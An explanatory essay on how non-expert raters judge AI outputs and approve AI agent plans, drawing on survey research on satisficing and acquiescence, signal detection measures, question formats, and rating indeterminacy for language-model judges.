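# How Non-Experts Judge AI Plans and Outputs: Question Format, Effort, and Questions of Fact and Value

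## What non-expert overseers decide, and how their judgement is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces or does and step in when something looks wrong. Much of this work falls to non-expert raters, people who judge an AI output or plan without specialist knowledge of its subject. For example, a contractor might mark which of two medical answers is better, or an office worker might click "approve" before an AI agent reorganises a shared drive. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running commands, moving files or sending messages.

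How well non-experts judge depends partly on whether they have to answer yes or no, pick a number, choose between two plans or write down what is wrong. Survey researchers have studied the effects of question format for decades, mostly with questions unrelated to AI. Few experiments have varied the format of questions about an AI agent's plan, so designers of approval screens have to borrow findings from other fields and guess how well they apply.

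### Labels, approvals and later review

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that making AI systems behave as people want involves human judgement at every stage. People curate the training data, state preferences between outputs, audit systems and oversee them while they complete tasks. Non-experts are mostly asked to provide a label, approve or reject a request, or review a batch of finished cases.

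Developers use labels to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use the reward model's scores to train the first model to produce more of what people would probably have rated highly. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists human feedback alongside other training methods: supervised instruction tuning, constitutional training (where a model criticises its own answers against written principles) and automated critique.

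A single label has almost no effect on its own, because the reward model learns from thousands of them. Many of the raters' random errors cancel out. But if raters all err in the same direction, for example by favouring answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to treat the error as quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, attributes simple mistakes to raters' limited time, attention or care. It also notes that raters sometimes do not see everything that makes an output good or bad, in which case no reward model can recover the missing information from their labels.

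Approval, unlike rating, takes effect at once, because the overseer is letting someone use an AI output or letting an agent carry out its plan. Other raters' judgements don't offset a mistaken approval, and the agent may have deleted files before anybody looks again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

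Later review happens after the work is done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where the overseer can halt, modify or override a single output before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, where developers and others act on data from days or weeks of use to prevent future harm. It also adds a compliance layer for regulations and contracts. A reviewer has more time than an approver and can see patterns across cases, but often cannot undo what the agent has already done.

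Much writing on oversight assumes that the overseer is better qualified than a non-expert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the typical overseer as a domain expert or someone trained to spot AI failures. Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. Neither description fits a person at home who lets an agent work on her own files.

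### A rater who knows less than the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sets out the problem for other researchers in *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda. A model produces text, code or actions whose quality somebody could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. One or more human raters state preferences about these outputs, and may also state how confident they are. The model knows more about the task than the raters and any AI systems that help them. Developers then use the raters' judgements to align the model, and the question is how to get good outputs even though the raters know less.

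AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell, just by reading it, whether or how it will run. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. They usually try to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones or give the judge help.

The statement is about training, but most of it also applies to approval, since the person approving an action may know less than the agent. The final step does not apply, because an approval allows an action to go ahead, while a label is used to train a model. In both settings, the assumption most open to doubt is that quality can be known.

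### One plan and five bottlenecks

Suppose a family keeps several thousand photographs in one online archive. An AI agent proposes to tidy it by finding duplicates, deleting the smaller copies and emailing the relatives a link. One member of the family has to decide whether to approve the plan.

She knows the photographs far better than the agent. She probably does not know how the agent identifies duplicates, or who will be able to open the link once it is shared. The smaller copy may be the one that somebody restored or captioned. The software may classify two photographs taken in the same minute as duplicates even though Grandmother has her eyes open in only one.

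In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, and the archive has a small version of each:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** The plan may look safer to her late in the evening, or after three earlier plans that went well.
- **Plural and contested values.** One cousin wants every picture shared, while another wants no pictures of her children online at all.
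- **Limited attention and throughput.** Nobody is going to inspect two thousand pairs of files.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** She has to imagine the archive after a plan that has not yet run, and compare it with the archive as it would be if she said no.
- **Expertise-limited verification.** She can click on the link, but she cannot audit its permissions.

Voudouris and colleagues think researchers have studied the cognitive and social side of such judgements surprisingly little, given how much of AI training depends on them.

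### The same plan as six questions

Whoever designs the approval screen can put the plan to her in quite different ways.

| Form | Question on the screen | What she gives back |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no item | "Do you approve this plan?" | Yes or no |
| Rating | "How safe is this plan, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)?" | A number |
| Comparison | "Which is better: this plan, or one that moves the smaller copies to a holding folder for 30 days?" | One of the two plans |
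| Open question | "What could go wrong if the agent carries out this plan?" | Her own words |
| Factual question | "Will every picture the agent deletes still exist in a larger copy?" | A claim that evidence could settle |
| Value-laden question | "Is it acceptable to email the link without first asking the people in the pictures?" | A verdict on which informed relatives may still differ |

The yes-or-no item and the comparison are forced choices, meaning the rater must pick exactly one listed answer. A designer can instead let her tick every answer she considers reasonable, and the ticked answers make up her response set. For example, if the options are the original plan, the plan with the holding folder, and leaving the archive alone, she might tick the last two. An answer to the open question is an open judgement, which the rater gives in her own words, for example as a list of faults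 or a reason.

Fact and value describe what a question is about, while the other labels describe the form of the answer, so a designer can combine them freely. "Will every deleted picture survive in a larger copy?" works as a yes-or-no question, or as an open one if the overseer has to say how she knows. "Do you approve this plan?" mixes fact and value, because a yes covers both a prediction that the family will lose nothing and a judgement that sharing is fine. Nobody can tell from the yes how much thought she gave to either. She may have checked the list of files, or she may have satisficed, settling for the first answer that seemed good enough. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026), a workshop proposal, lists satisficing among the distortions that contaminate the feedback behind production AI systems.

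### Why accuracy is not enough

Counting how often raters decide correctly across many plans can be a badly misleading way to test whether a change of wording helps, even though it is the obvious method.

When most plans are sound, a rater who catches half of the flawed ones can have nearly the same accuracy as one who catches none. For example, if 20 of 100 plans are flawed, a rater who rejects 10 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones is right about 10 flawed and 72 sound plans, so her accuracy is 82%. A rater who approves all 100 without reading them is right about the 80 sound plans, so his accuracy is 80%.

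The remedy is to count flawed and sound items separately. The detection rate, H (for "hit"), is the share of flawed items the rater rejects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items the rater rejects. For the first rater, H = 10/20 = 0.5 and F = 8/80 = 0.1. For the second, both rates are zero, which shows that this rater missed every flawed item.

Signal detection theory turns this pair of rates into two numbers that are easier to interpret. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, but it applies wherever people make decisions from noisy evidence. The theory assumes that plans vary in how strongly they strike the rater as wrong. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for sound plans and another for flawed plans. The curves have the same width and overlap, but the curve for flawed plans is centred higher.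 The rater rejects any plan whose impression of wrongness is stronger than a certain cut-off.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). It expresses how well the rater tells flawed items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point halfway between the centres, and it expresses how far the rater leans towards approving. Both follow from H and F:

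d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z(p) gives the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share p of the area under the standard bell curve lies. Half of the area lies below the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. For the rate of 0.1 in the example, z(0.1) = −1.28. In spreadsheet programs, the function is called NORM.S.INV.

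The formulas for d' and c can be derived by placing the centre of the sound plans at 0, the centre of the flawed plans at d' and the cut-off at k. A share F of the sound plans lies above k, so k = −z(F). A share H of the flawed plans lies above k, so d' − k = z(H). Adding the two equations eliminates k and gives the formula for d'. Subtracting the halfway point, d'/2, from k gives the formula for c.

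For the first rater, then, d' = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and c = −(0 − 1.28)/2 = 0.64. A d' of zero would mean that she rejects flawed and sound plans at the same rate, so her d' of 1.28 means that she can tell them apart to some degree. Her positive c means that she leans towards approving plans, and a negative c would mean that she leans towards rejecting them.

Suppose her sensitivity stays the same but her cut-off moves to the halfway point, so that c = 0. She now rejects about 15 of the 20 flawed plans and about 21 of the 80 sound ones. Her accuracy falls to about 74%, well below that of the man who read nothing. She catches five more flawed plans but raises thirteen more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a ruined archive is more than 2.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. The family has to judge that, because the statistics don't measure how bad each outcome would be.

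A rater's sensitivity also varies with what she is shown. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, point out that overseers must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. If the approval screen never mentions captions, even a very careful reader will have a d' near zero for plans that destroy captions. Gaube and colleagues include the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions among the influences on interpretation, and such downsides are a natural reason for a rater to move her cut-off.

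*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what counting detections and false alarms separately can reveal. In the experiment, five large language models accepted or rejected an assistant's restaurant recommendations. The researchers varied how elaborately the assistant claimed to have checked its work and whether labels tied each review to its restaurant. Over 4,551 judgements, the pooled detection rate never dropped below 99%, but more detailed claims made the most susceptible model readier to reject, raising its false alarm rate from 58% to 96%. The direction of the effect may well differ for human raters, especially since the errors these models had to catch were easy to spot, with the evidence against a bad recommendation always on display. The method of counting the two separately is more likely to carry over to people than the result, because Chen and colleagues took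 the distinction between sensitivity and readiness to respond from decades of research on human operators. That research found that decision aids can change how readily people respond without changing their sensitivity.

The measure d' has no value for the man who approved everything, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding half a rejection to each count and one item to each total. The correction gives him a d' of about 0.5, but only because there were fewer flawed plans than sound ones. Small samples are a more common problem. With 20 flawed plans, an observed detection rate of 0.5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Flawed items are often scarce, and AISI expects that a human auditor will by default see a stream of cases that is nearly all fine.

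### Who decides which plans are flawed

H is a share of the flawed plans and F is a share of the sound ones, so calculating either requires knowing which plans are flawed. Experimenters make sure they know by planting the flaws themselves. Chen and colleagues prepared two recommendations for each of their 19 tasks, one that satisfied every criterion and one that violated exactly one. A researcher could do the same with the photo archive by including a pair of files in which only the smaller copy has a caption and counting how many raters stop the plan.

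The sorting is harder in ordinary use. A plan that the rater rejects never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Experts may also disagree, even on technical matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) criticises current proposals for scalable oversight for assuming that a single human can judge each piece of a task clearly and correctly, when human experts will probably still disagree about some pieces.

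Questions of value need a standard before anyone can score the answers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to inaccurate and unfair outputs. It treats inaccuracy as the straightforward case, whereas an overseer can detect unfairness only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. The email to the relatives raises the same difficulty. A researcher could treat one cousin's view as the right answer and compute a d', but the number would measure how closely the rater agrees with that cousin.

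## Why yes-or-no questions invite a quick yes

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing the first acceptable option one finds. A woman selling her house satisfices if she decides on a price and takes the first offer above it. A later buyer might have paid more, but she would have had to wait. Simon thought that people with limited time and information mostly choose this way, and often sensibly.

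The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991. Working out a good answer takes effort, respondents have to give dozens of answers, and nobody checks how hard they thought about any of them. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) sets out the theory and the evidence for it. Approving an AI plan is similar in some ways. Somebody else wrote the question, it often interrupts other work, and nobody can tell from a yes how carefully the person considered the plan.

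### Four steps, and how people skimp on them

A careful respondent interprets the question, recalls what is relevant, combines it into one judgement, and picks the listed answer that best matches. Suppose the woman with the family photo archive sees "Do you approve this plan?" She has to work out that approving covers the email to the relatives as well as the deletions. She has to remember which pictures somebody restored or captioned, and probably open a few folders, since much of the evidence was never in her memory. Then she has to weigh a tidier archive against the chance of losing something. Finally, she has to turn "fine, but ask my cousin first" into a yes or a no.

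In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps but takes less care over each. The woman might open one folder instead of ten. In strong satisficing, she skips the search and the judgement. She glances at the question, looks for a cue in its wording that points to an answer she could defend, and gives that answer. Krosnick treats thorough answering and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, so most people fall between them.

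Weak and strong satisficing call for different remedies. Putting a danger in the first line may help someone who skims the plan (weak satisficing) notice it, but a better summary won't help someone who doesn't read at all (strong satisficing).

### When people satisfice

Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is hard, when the respondent has less ability, and when she has less motivation to answer well.

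A question's difficulty depends on its wording, the work of finding and handling the relevant information, the pace of the questions and any distractions. A plan listing forty file operations with technical names is difficult in most of these ways. The designer can reduce some of this difficulty by showing the same plan as a page of thumbnails of the pictures the user would lose.

Krosnick uses "ability" to mean skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and having a judgement ready before the question comes. A very clever non-expert rater may still lack the last two. If she has never thought about who can open a shared link, she has to form a view on the spot.

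Motivation depends on how much a person enjoys thinking, how important the topic is to her, whether she believes her answers will have useful consequences, how the interviewer behaves, and how tired she is. Raters who label outputs and people who approve plans probably differ here. A contractor whose label is one of thousands has little reason to believe that this one matters, whereas the woman's own photographs are at stake. But she also wants the archive tidied, and only a yes gets it tidied. A survey respondent usually gains nothing extra by saying yes. (Fatigue and habit over a long series of requests are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

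In the studies Krosnick reviews, yes-saying was more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, among tired respondents, on harder questions, and on the telephone than face to face, as the theory predicts. But it was no more common among people who thought the topic unimportant, felt weakly about it or held their opinion with little confidence. Krosnick acknowledges this as the one piece of evidence that doesn't fit the theory. It matters for approvals because designers are tempted to assume that people will read a plan carefully when their own files are involved, and these studies don't support that assumption.

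### Why the quick answer is yes

A rater in a hurry could just as easily say no as yes, so haste alone does not explain acquiescence, the tendency to say yes or agree regardless of a question's content. Researchers have offered three main explanations for it.

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, to politeness. On this view, agreeing is more courteous than disagreeing, and some people are agreeable in everything they do. The tendency persists for a while but is less fixed than some other parts of personality. People's levels of acquiescence correlate at about 0.75 with their levels a month later, but at only about 0.35 after four years. Krosnick also reports that more studies failed to find a link between acquiescence and giving in to other people's views and requests than found one.

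Sociologists have proposed that respondents who see the researcher as their social superior defer by endorsing whatever the researcher seems to believe. Some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but just as many did not.

Krosnick favours the explanation that people habitually look for confirming evidence. Most people who read a statement begin by searching for reasons to think it true. If they run out of energy before they reach the reasons against it, they agree. This is weak satisficing. Studies that recorded people's thoughts and response times found this habit with agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions. Krosnick's theory also allows for politeness, since strong satisficers may skip the search and say yes because it seems polite.

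The satisficing account is the best supported of the three, mainly because neither personality nor status explains why the same person says yes more often when she is tired or the question is hard. It is also the most likely to apply to an approval screen, because a person can look for reasons to say yes even when there is no questioner to please. Nobody owes an AI agent courtesy, and surveys by human interviewers can't show whether people feel they do. If satisficing is the main cause, asking people what could go wrong before they decide should help more than a neutral tone of voice. If deference is the main cause, it should matter more whether the screen presents the plan as the system's recommendation.

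### How large the effect is

Krosnick puts acquiescence at about 10% on average. He bases this on several kinds of comparison:

- Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- In eight other studies, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when it stood beside the alternative.
- In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both.

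People favor "agree" even when there is no question to answer. If an experimenter asks them to guess which answer he has in mind, they guess "agree" much more often than "disagree".

These figures come from agree/disagree questions, but Krosnick reports comparable acquiescence with true/false and yes/no questions. On factual questions, people are right more often when the right answer is yes. But a general habit of agreeing may affect yes/no questions somewhat less. People's acquiescence on one set of yes/no questions correlated at only 0.16 with their acquiescence on another set, compared with 0.34 for agree/disagree questions.

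The 10% is also an average over enormously different questions. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), ran six surveys in the United States and China with 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories. They wrote two versions of each question with opposite meanings and showed each respondent one at random. For instance, some people judged whether Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged whether he did not. If nobody acquiesced, both versions would give the same estimate of how many people believe the claim, apart from chance differences.

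For 52 of the 53 questions, the original version gave the higher estimate, though sometimes by a tiny margin. In the most striking American case, 64% appeared to believe that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server under the affirmative wording, compared with 22% under the negative wording. Hill and Roberts had already removed respondents who failed attention checks, so the remaining respondents were not simply clicking at random. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect either.

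Clumsy rewording is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although a negated question isn't always the exact opposite of the original. Hill and Roberts looked separately at 35 questions whose two versions differed by little more than the word "not", and found a slightly larger average bias there than on the other questions (8.9 against 7.3 points). They suspect that clumsy rewording may well explain the single exception among the 53 questions, which was about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

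The Chinese respondents, who had to judge many rumours about American politics, generally acquiesced more than the American ones. Hill and Roberts suggest unfamiliarity as the reason. Less educated and less numerate Americans also acquiesced more, as did those with very conservative or very liberal views. Someone judging a plan full of unfamiliar permissions is probably more like the Chinese respondents than like an American voter with a settled opinion, so 10% could be too low for that person.

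### Asking for the answer instead of agreement

One way to avoid the problem is to ask a question that contains no statement to agree with. For example, "Do you agree that your health is excellent?" can become "How would you rate your health: excellent, very good, good, fair or bad?" Survey researchers call the second version item-specific because its answers are points on the scale the question is about.

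Item-specific answers are also easier to interpret. Somebody who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or so consistently happy that "generally" seems too weak. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) gives the example of a man who loves his wife and so disagrees that he likes her. A no to "Do you approve this plan?" is just as ambiguous, since it may mean "never", "not today", "yes, but without the email" or "I don't understand this".

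The largest test of the two formats comes from the European Social Survey, a survey of the general public in many countries. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, had the same people answer the same questions in two formats, about an hour apart, and gave different random groups different pairs of formats. They then split each answer into parts:

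Y = hT + e

T = vF + mM

Y is the recorded answer, T is its stable part and e is random error. T consists of F, the opinion the researcher wants to measure, and M, the respondent's own way of using that type of scale. For example, a person who agrees with everything has a high M on agree/disagree scales. When Y, T, F and M are standardized, h² is the question's reliability (the share of the variation in answers that isn't random) and v² is its validity (the share of the stable variation that comes from the opinion). Their product, h²v², is the question's quality, the share of the variation in answers that the opinion explains.

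In the item-specific version of one question, people said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. Averaged over 14 countries, this version had a reliability of 0.74 and a validity of 1, so its quality was 0.74. When people instead had to agree or disagree that doctors "usually" do so, reliability was 0.59 and validity 0.62, and quality fell to 0.37. With "rarely" in place of "usually", quality was 0.20. Questions about immigration, asked in 23 countries, showed a similar gap, with a quality of 0.85 to 0.89 for the main item-specific version and about 0.5 for a five-point agree/disagree scale.

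Item-specific questions didn't always do better. When people were asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, the item-specific version had a quality of just 0.21, less than half that of the agree/disagree version with "usually". Saris and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what doctors keep from them. A non-expert judging an AI plan often lacks the relevant knowledge too, and no set of answer options can supply it. In Belgium, three questions about people's jobs did far better when they asked how true a statement was than when they were item-specific, although the reverse held in the nine other countries.

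Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer also take seriously the theoretical objection that people may acquiesce mostly when they have no opinion. If so, an item-specific question would only make these people answer at random, whereas a question they all say yes to at least makes them easier to spot. Their survey of Dutch voters fits the first part of this argument. Nearly everyone had a firm view on whether it is important that many citizens vote, and reversing the statement made almost no difference (91% agreed with one version and 93% disagreed with the other). But even for this question, the item-specific version was much more reliable, at 0.88 against 0.46 and 0.36 for the two agree/disagree versions. Yes-saying can hardly account for that difference, so the agree/disagree format must have other faults.

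Not everyone accepts that changing the format is worth the trouble. Yphtach Lelkes and Rebecca Weiss, in *Much Ado About Acquiescence* (2015), disputed that item-specific questions are more reliable or valid. They were right that the evidence was less uniform than the European results suggest, as a later review confirms. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, found 20 experiments that compared the two formats directly. Not every experiment measured everything, and these are the counts for four of the measures:

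| Measure | Item-specific did better | Agree/disagree did better | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Giving similar answers to a whole batch of questions | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A tally like this counts small and large experiments equally, but it shows how often the advantage failed to appear. Dykema and colleagues still recommend item-specific questions for most purposes. That seems reasonable, since switching to them sometimes helped with validity and acquiescence and never made either worse.

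Some of the benefit of item-specific questions may come from their answer options, which usually change from question to question. An agree/disagree question requires two extra steps, because the respondent has to compare her view with a word like "extremely" and then decide whether the gap between them counts as disagreement. But in a long batch, every statement has the same answer options, so people memorise them and stop thinking. Eye-tracking studies found that people look at item-specific options for longer, although a longer look can be a sign of confusion as well as thought.

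Approval screens normally show the same two buttons. A designer could replace "Do you agree that this plan is safe?" with "How likely is it that the agent deletes a picture that has no larger copy?" and offer answers from "not at all likely" to "very likely". The agent still needs a go-ahead or a refusal, so somebody has to decide how likely is too likely. The designer or the family can set that threshold in advance, instead of leaving it implicit in one person's idea of "safe".

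### What an automatic yes does to detection

The effect of acquiescence on approvals depends on what a yes means. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful raters reject 70% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones (H = 0.7 and F = 0.1), and that 10% of all answers are an automatic yes from people who haven't considered the plan.

If the question is "Is this plan sound?", an automatic yes approves the plan. Only the careful 90% of answers can be rejections, so H = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and F = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the question is "Does this plan have a fault?", an automatic yes rejects the plan. The careful answers include the same rejections as before, and the automatic ones add 0.1 to both rates, so H = 0.73 and F = 0.19.

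| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answers only | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| "Is this plan sound?" | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| "Does this plan have a fault?" | 0.73 | 0.19 | 1.49 | 0.13 |

The second wording catches more flawed plans, but the extra rejections fall on plans at random. With 20 flawed plans among 100, it catches two more flawed plans and blocks eight more sound ones, the same ratio that random rejection would give on average. With either wording, sensitivity (d') is lower than that of the careful raters, because an automatic answer contains no information about the plan.

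The reversed wording is more useful for measuring the share of automatic answers. Both H and F are exactly 0.1 higher under the second wording, and 0.1 is that share. In general, if the share is a, each rate is (1 − a) times the careful rate under the first wording and that amount plus a under the second, so the difference is a. Because the difference is the same for flawed and sound plans, the designer can measure it without knowing which plans are flawed. She can show each wording to a random half of the raters and compare how often the two halves reject plans. If 20 of every 100 plans are flawed, the two halves would reject 19.8% and 29.8%.

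She needs many answers, because even with 400 in each group, the margin of error on a gap of 10 percentage points is about 6 points either way. Once she has estimated a, she can divide by 1 − a to recover the careful raters' rates, as in 0.63/0.9 = 0.7.

Hill and Roberts correct their own estimates differently, by averaging the two wordings. In this example, the average would be H = 0.68 and F = 0.14, the same as if the inattentive raters had tossed a coin. Saris and colleagues object to balancing opposite statements because it puts everyone who acquiesces near the middle of the scale, and there is no reason to think they belong there.

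Both corrections assume that people say yes automatically equally often under both wordings. Hill and Roberts stress that they have not tested this assumption, and they advise researchers to also report the results for each wording separately. Approval screens present three further difficulties.

The two questions have to be true opposites. If one asks whether a plan is sound and the other asks whether it has a fault, a careful rater who finds a small fault in a plan that is sound on the whole could honestly answer yes to both, and her answers would look like acquiescence. Asking "Does this plan have a fault serious enough to stop it?" makes that mistake less likely.

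Negative wording also causes errors. In one experiment that Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer describe, people's error rate was 2% on plain statements about numbers and 35% on statements containing "not". So "Is this plan not sound?" would be a bad way to reverse "Is this plan sound?"

The comparison also detects only one kind of inattention, which is saying yes automatically. If 10% of people click whichever button lets the agent continue, whatever the question says, then H = 0.63 and F = 0.09 under both wordings, and the gap is zero. People who click at random don't produce a gap either. So the absence of a gap doesn't prove that anyone read the plan.

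### From surveys to approvals

None of these survey experiments asked respondents to approve an action. They described their health, opinions or beliefs about politics, and nothing happened as a result of their answers.

The survey findings most likely to apply to approving AI plans are those that depend on how people handle a statement. An approver who reads "This plan is safe to run" can start with the reasons for believing it and stop early, just as a survey respondent can. Hill and Roberts's results are the closest match, since their questions were mostly about facts that respondents often knew little about. A plain no will probably also be as hard to interpret on an approval screen as in a questionnaire.

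The size of the effect is much less certain. Real consequences might make people more careful. Hill and Roberts's payments for accuracy are some evidence against this, although losing a bonus is much less serious than losing family photographs. Fear of damage could even make some people refuse too readily. But a yes on an approval screen also gets the work done, which gives people a reason to approve that survey respondents don't have. The 10% from attitude surveys doesn't show which of these influences is strongest, so a designer would do better to run the two-wording comparison on her own screen.

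*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives a good reason not to run the test on language models instead of people, even though models cost less and don't get bored. Braun gave five models nine tasks in total, with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, a model might have to say whether a contract clause was valid or void. In the yes/no version, it would have to answer "Is this clause valid?" A model with the human tendency to say yes should answer yes more often than it chose "valid" in the neutral version.

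In English, all five models did the opposite. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option (such as "void") in 37% of the neutral questions, but answered no to 63% of the yes/no questions. Across the models, negative answers rose by 31% to 203%. Asking "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" had a similar effect. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but not in a consistent direction.

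Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, partly because four of the five also seemed to say no too often to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" This part of the argument is weaker, because Braun compares the number of noes with the number of times the models had chosen "void", although a no to this question means that the clause is valid. All five models said no less often than they had chosen "valid". A tendency to reject whatever description the question proposes would fit the English results better.

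For a designer testing an approval screen, the models' tendency to say no matters more than the explanation for it. Simulated raters like these would say no too often to "Is this plan sound?", whereas people probably say yes too often, so relying on the simulated raters would lead her to correct the screen in the wrong direction. Newer models may well behave differently, since those tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Braun also used only legal texts and tried only one phrasing for each version. Before using models as stand-ins for people, the designer would have to check their answers against those of real people who had seen the same two wordings.

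## Forced choices, ratings and comparisons of AI outputs

A man asks a chatbot for brutally honest feedback on a poem he wrote for his wife's birthday. The chatbot replies, "This reads like the back of a shampoo bottle. Throw it away and start again." A company asks a rater whether this reply is toxic, which it defines as rude or disrespectful. The reply is rude, but it is what the man asked for, so the rater could defend either answer.

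The respondent here could accept either of two answers but can tick only one box. This problem is different from acquiescence, which better wording would reduce. Any closed format, where the designer lists the possible answers, loses part of her judgement, and different formats lose different parts.

| Format | Question | Her answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Is this reply toxic?" | No | That she would also have accepted a yes |
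| Rating | "How toxic is it, from 1 to 5?" | 3 | Whether she finds it mildly toxic, or would give it 1 on one reading and 5 on another |
| Comparison | "Which is more toxic: this reply, or 'It rhymes, at least'?" | This reply | Whether either of them is toxic |
| Response set | "Tick every answer you consider reasonable." | Toxic, not toxic | Which answer she leans towards |
| Forced choice with a way out | "Toxic, not toxic or unsure?" | Unsure | Whether she sees two readings, lacks information or didn't read the reply |

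### When two answers are reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition "rating indeterminacy". An item is indeterminate if the rating criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater may consider more than one rating correct. The paper traces this to missing context, imprecise definitions and fundamental disagreement among raters. The poem could involve all three. The rater may not know that the man asked for brutality, the word "disrespectful" is vague, and people disagree about whether harsh words are rude when someone has asked for them.

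Indeterminacy, where a single rater could accept more than one answer, differs from disagreement between raters. If 30 of 100 raters choose "toxic" and 70 choose "not toxic", the count shows that they disagree, but not how many of them could have accepted the other answer.

The missing quantity is easy to define. Let O be the share of raters who choose "toxic" when they must pick one answer, and let R be the share who include "toxic" in their response set. Everyone who chooses "toxic" presumably considers it reasonable, so R is at least as large as O. It also includes some of the people who chose "not toxic". If β is the share of those people who would have accepted "toxic" as well, then

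R = O + β(1 − O)

If O = 0.3, R is 0.3 when β = 0 and 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 when β = 0.3. Suppose the company withholds any reply that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic. It would show the man his reply when β = 0 and withhold it when β = 0.3, although the forced choices are identical. By hiring more raters, the company would get a more precise O but learn nothing about β.

The company chooses the cut-off, which here is one half. An app for children might withhold a reply if a tenth of the raters could call it toxic. The company can set this cut-off openly if it collects response sets. When raters are forced to choose one answer, each settles the doubtful cases by a private rule, such as giving the chatbot the benefit of the doubt.

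This also affects which replies count as flawed, and therefore the detection and false alarm rates. Rejecting the reply about the poem is a false alarm if the majority of forced choices determines whether it is flawed, but a correct detection if response sets are used instead and β is 0.3.

### How forced choices can pick the wrong automated judge

Guerdan and colleagues were mainly interested in automated judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Developers usually check such a judge by counting how often it agrees with human forced choices. An example adapted from the paper shows how this can go wrong. Here 100 people and two judges, Z and W, rate the same reply, with each judge answering 100 times:

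| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Choice when both seem reasonable | Forced choices of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 50 | 10 | Not toxic | 40 |
| Judge Z | 0 | 60 | 40 | Toxic | 40 |
| Judge W | 40 | 50 | 10 | Toxic | 50 |

W accepts exactly the same answers as people do, but its forced choices are 10 points off because it breaks ties the other way. Z never finds "toxic" the only reasonable answer, yet its forced choices match people's perfectly because a second difference happens to cancel out the first.

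To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The tasks used existing human ratings, with 3 to 100 per item, and covered properties such as the toxicity of online comments, the fluency and factual consistency of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. The models answered each item ten times in each of two formats. One prompt asked for the option that best applied, and the other asked for all options that could reasonably apply.

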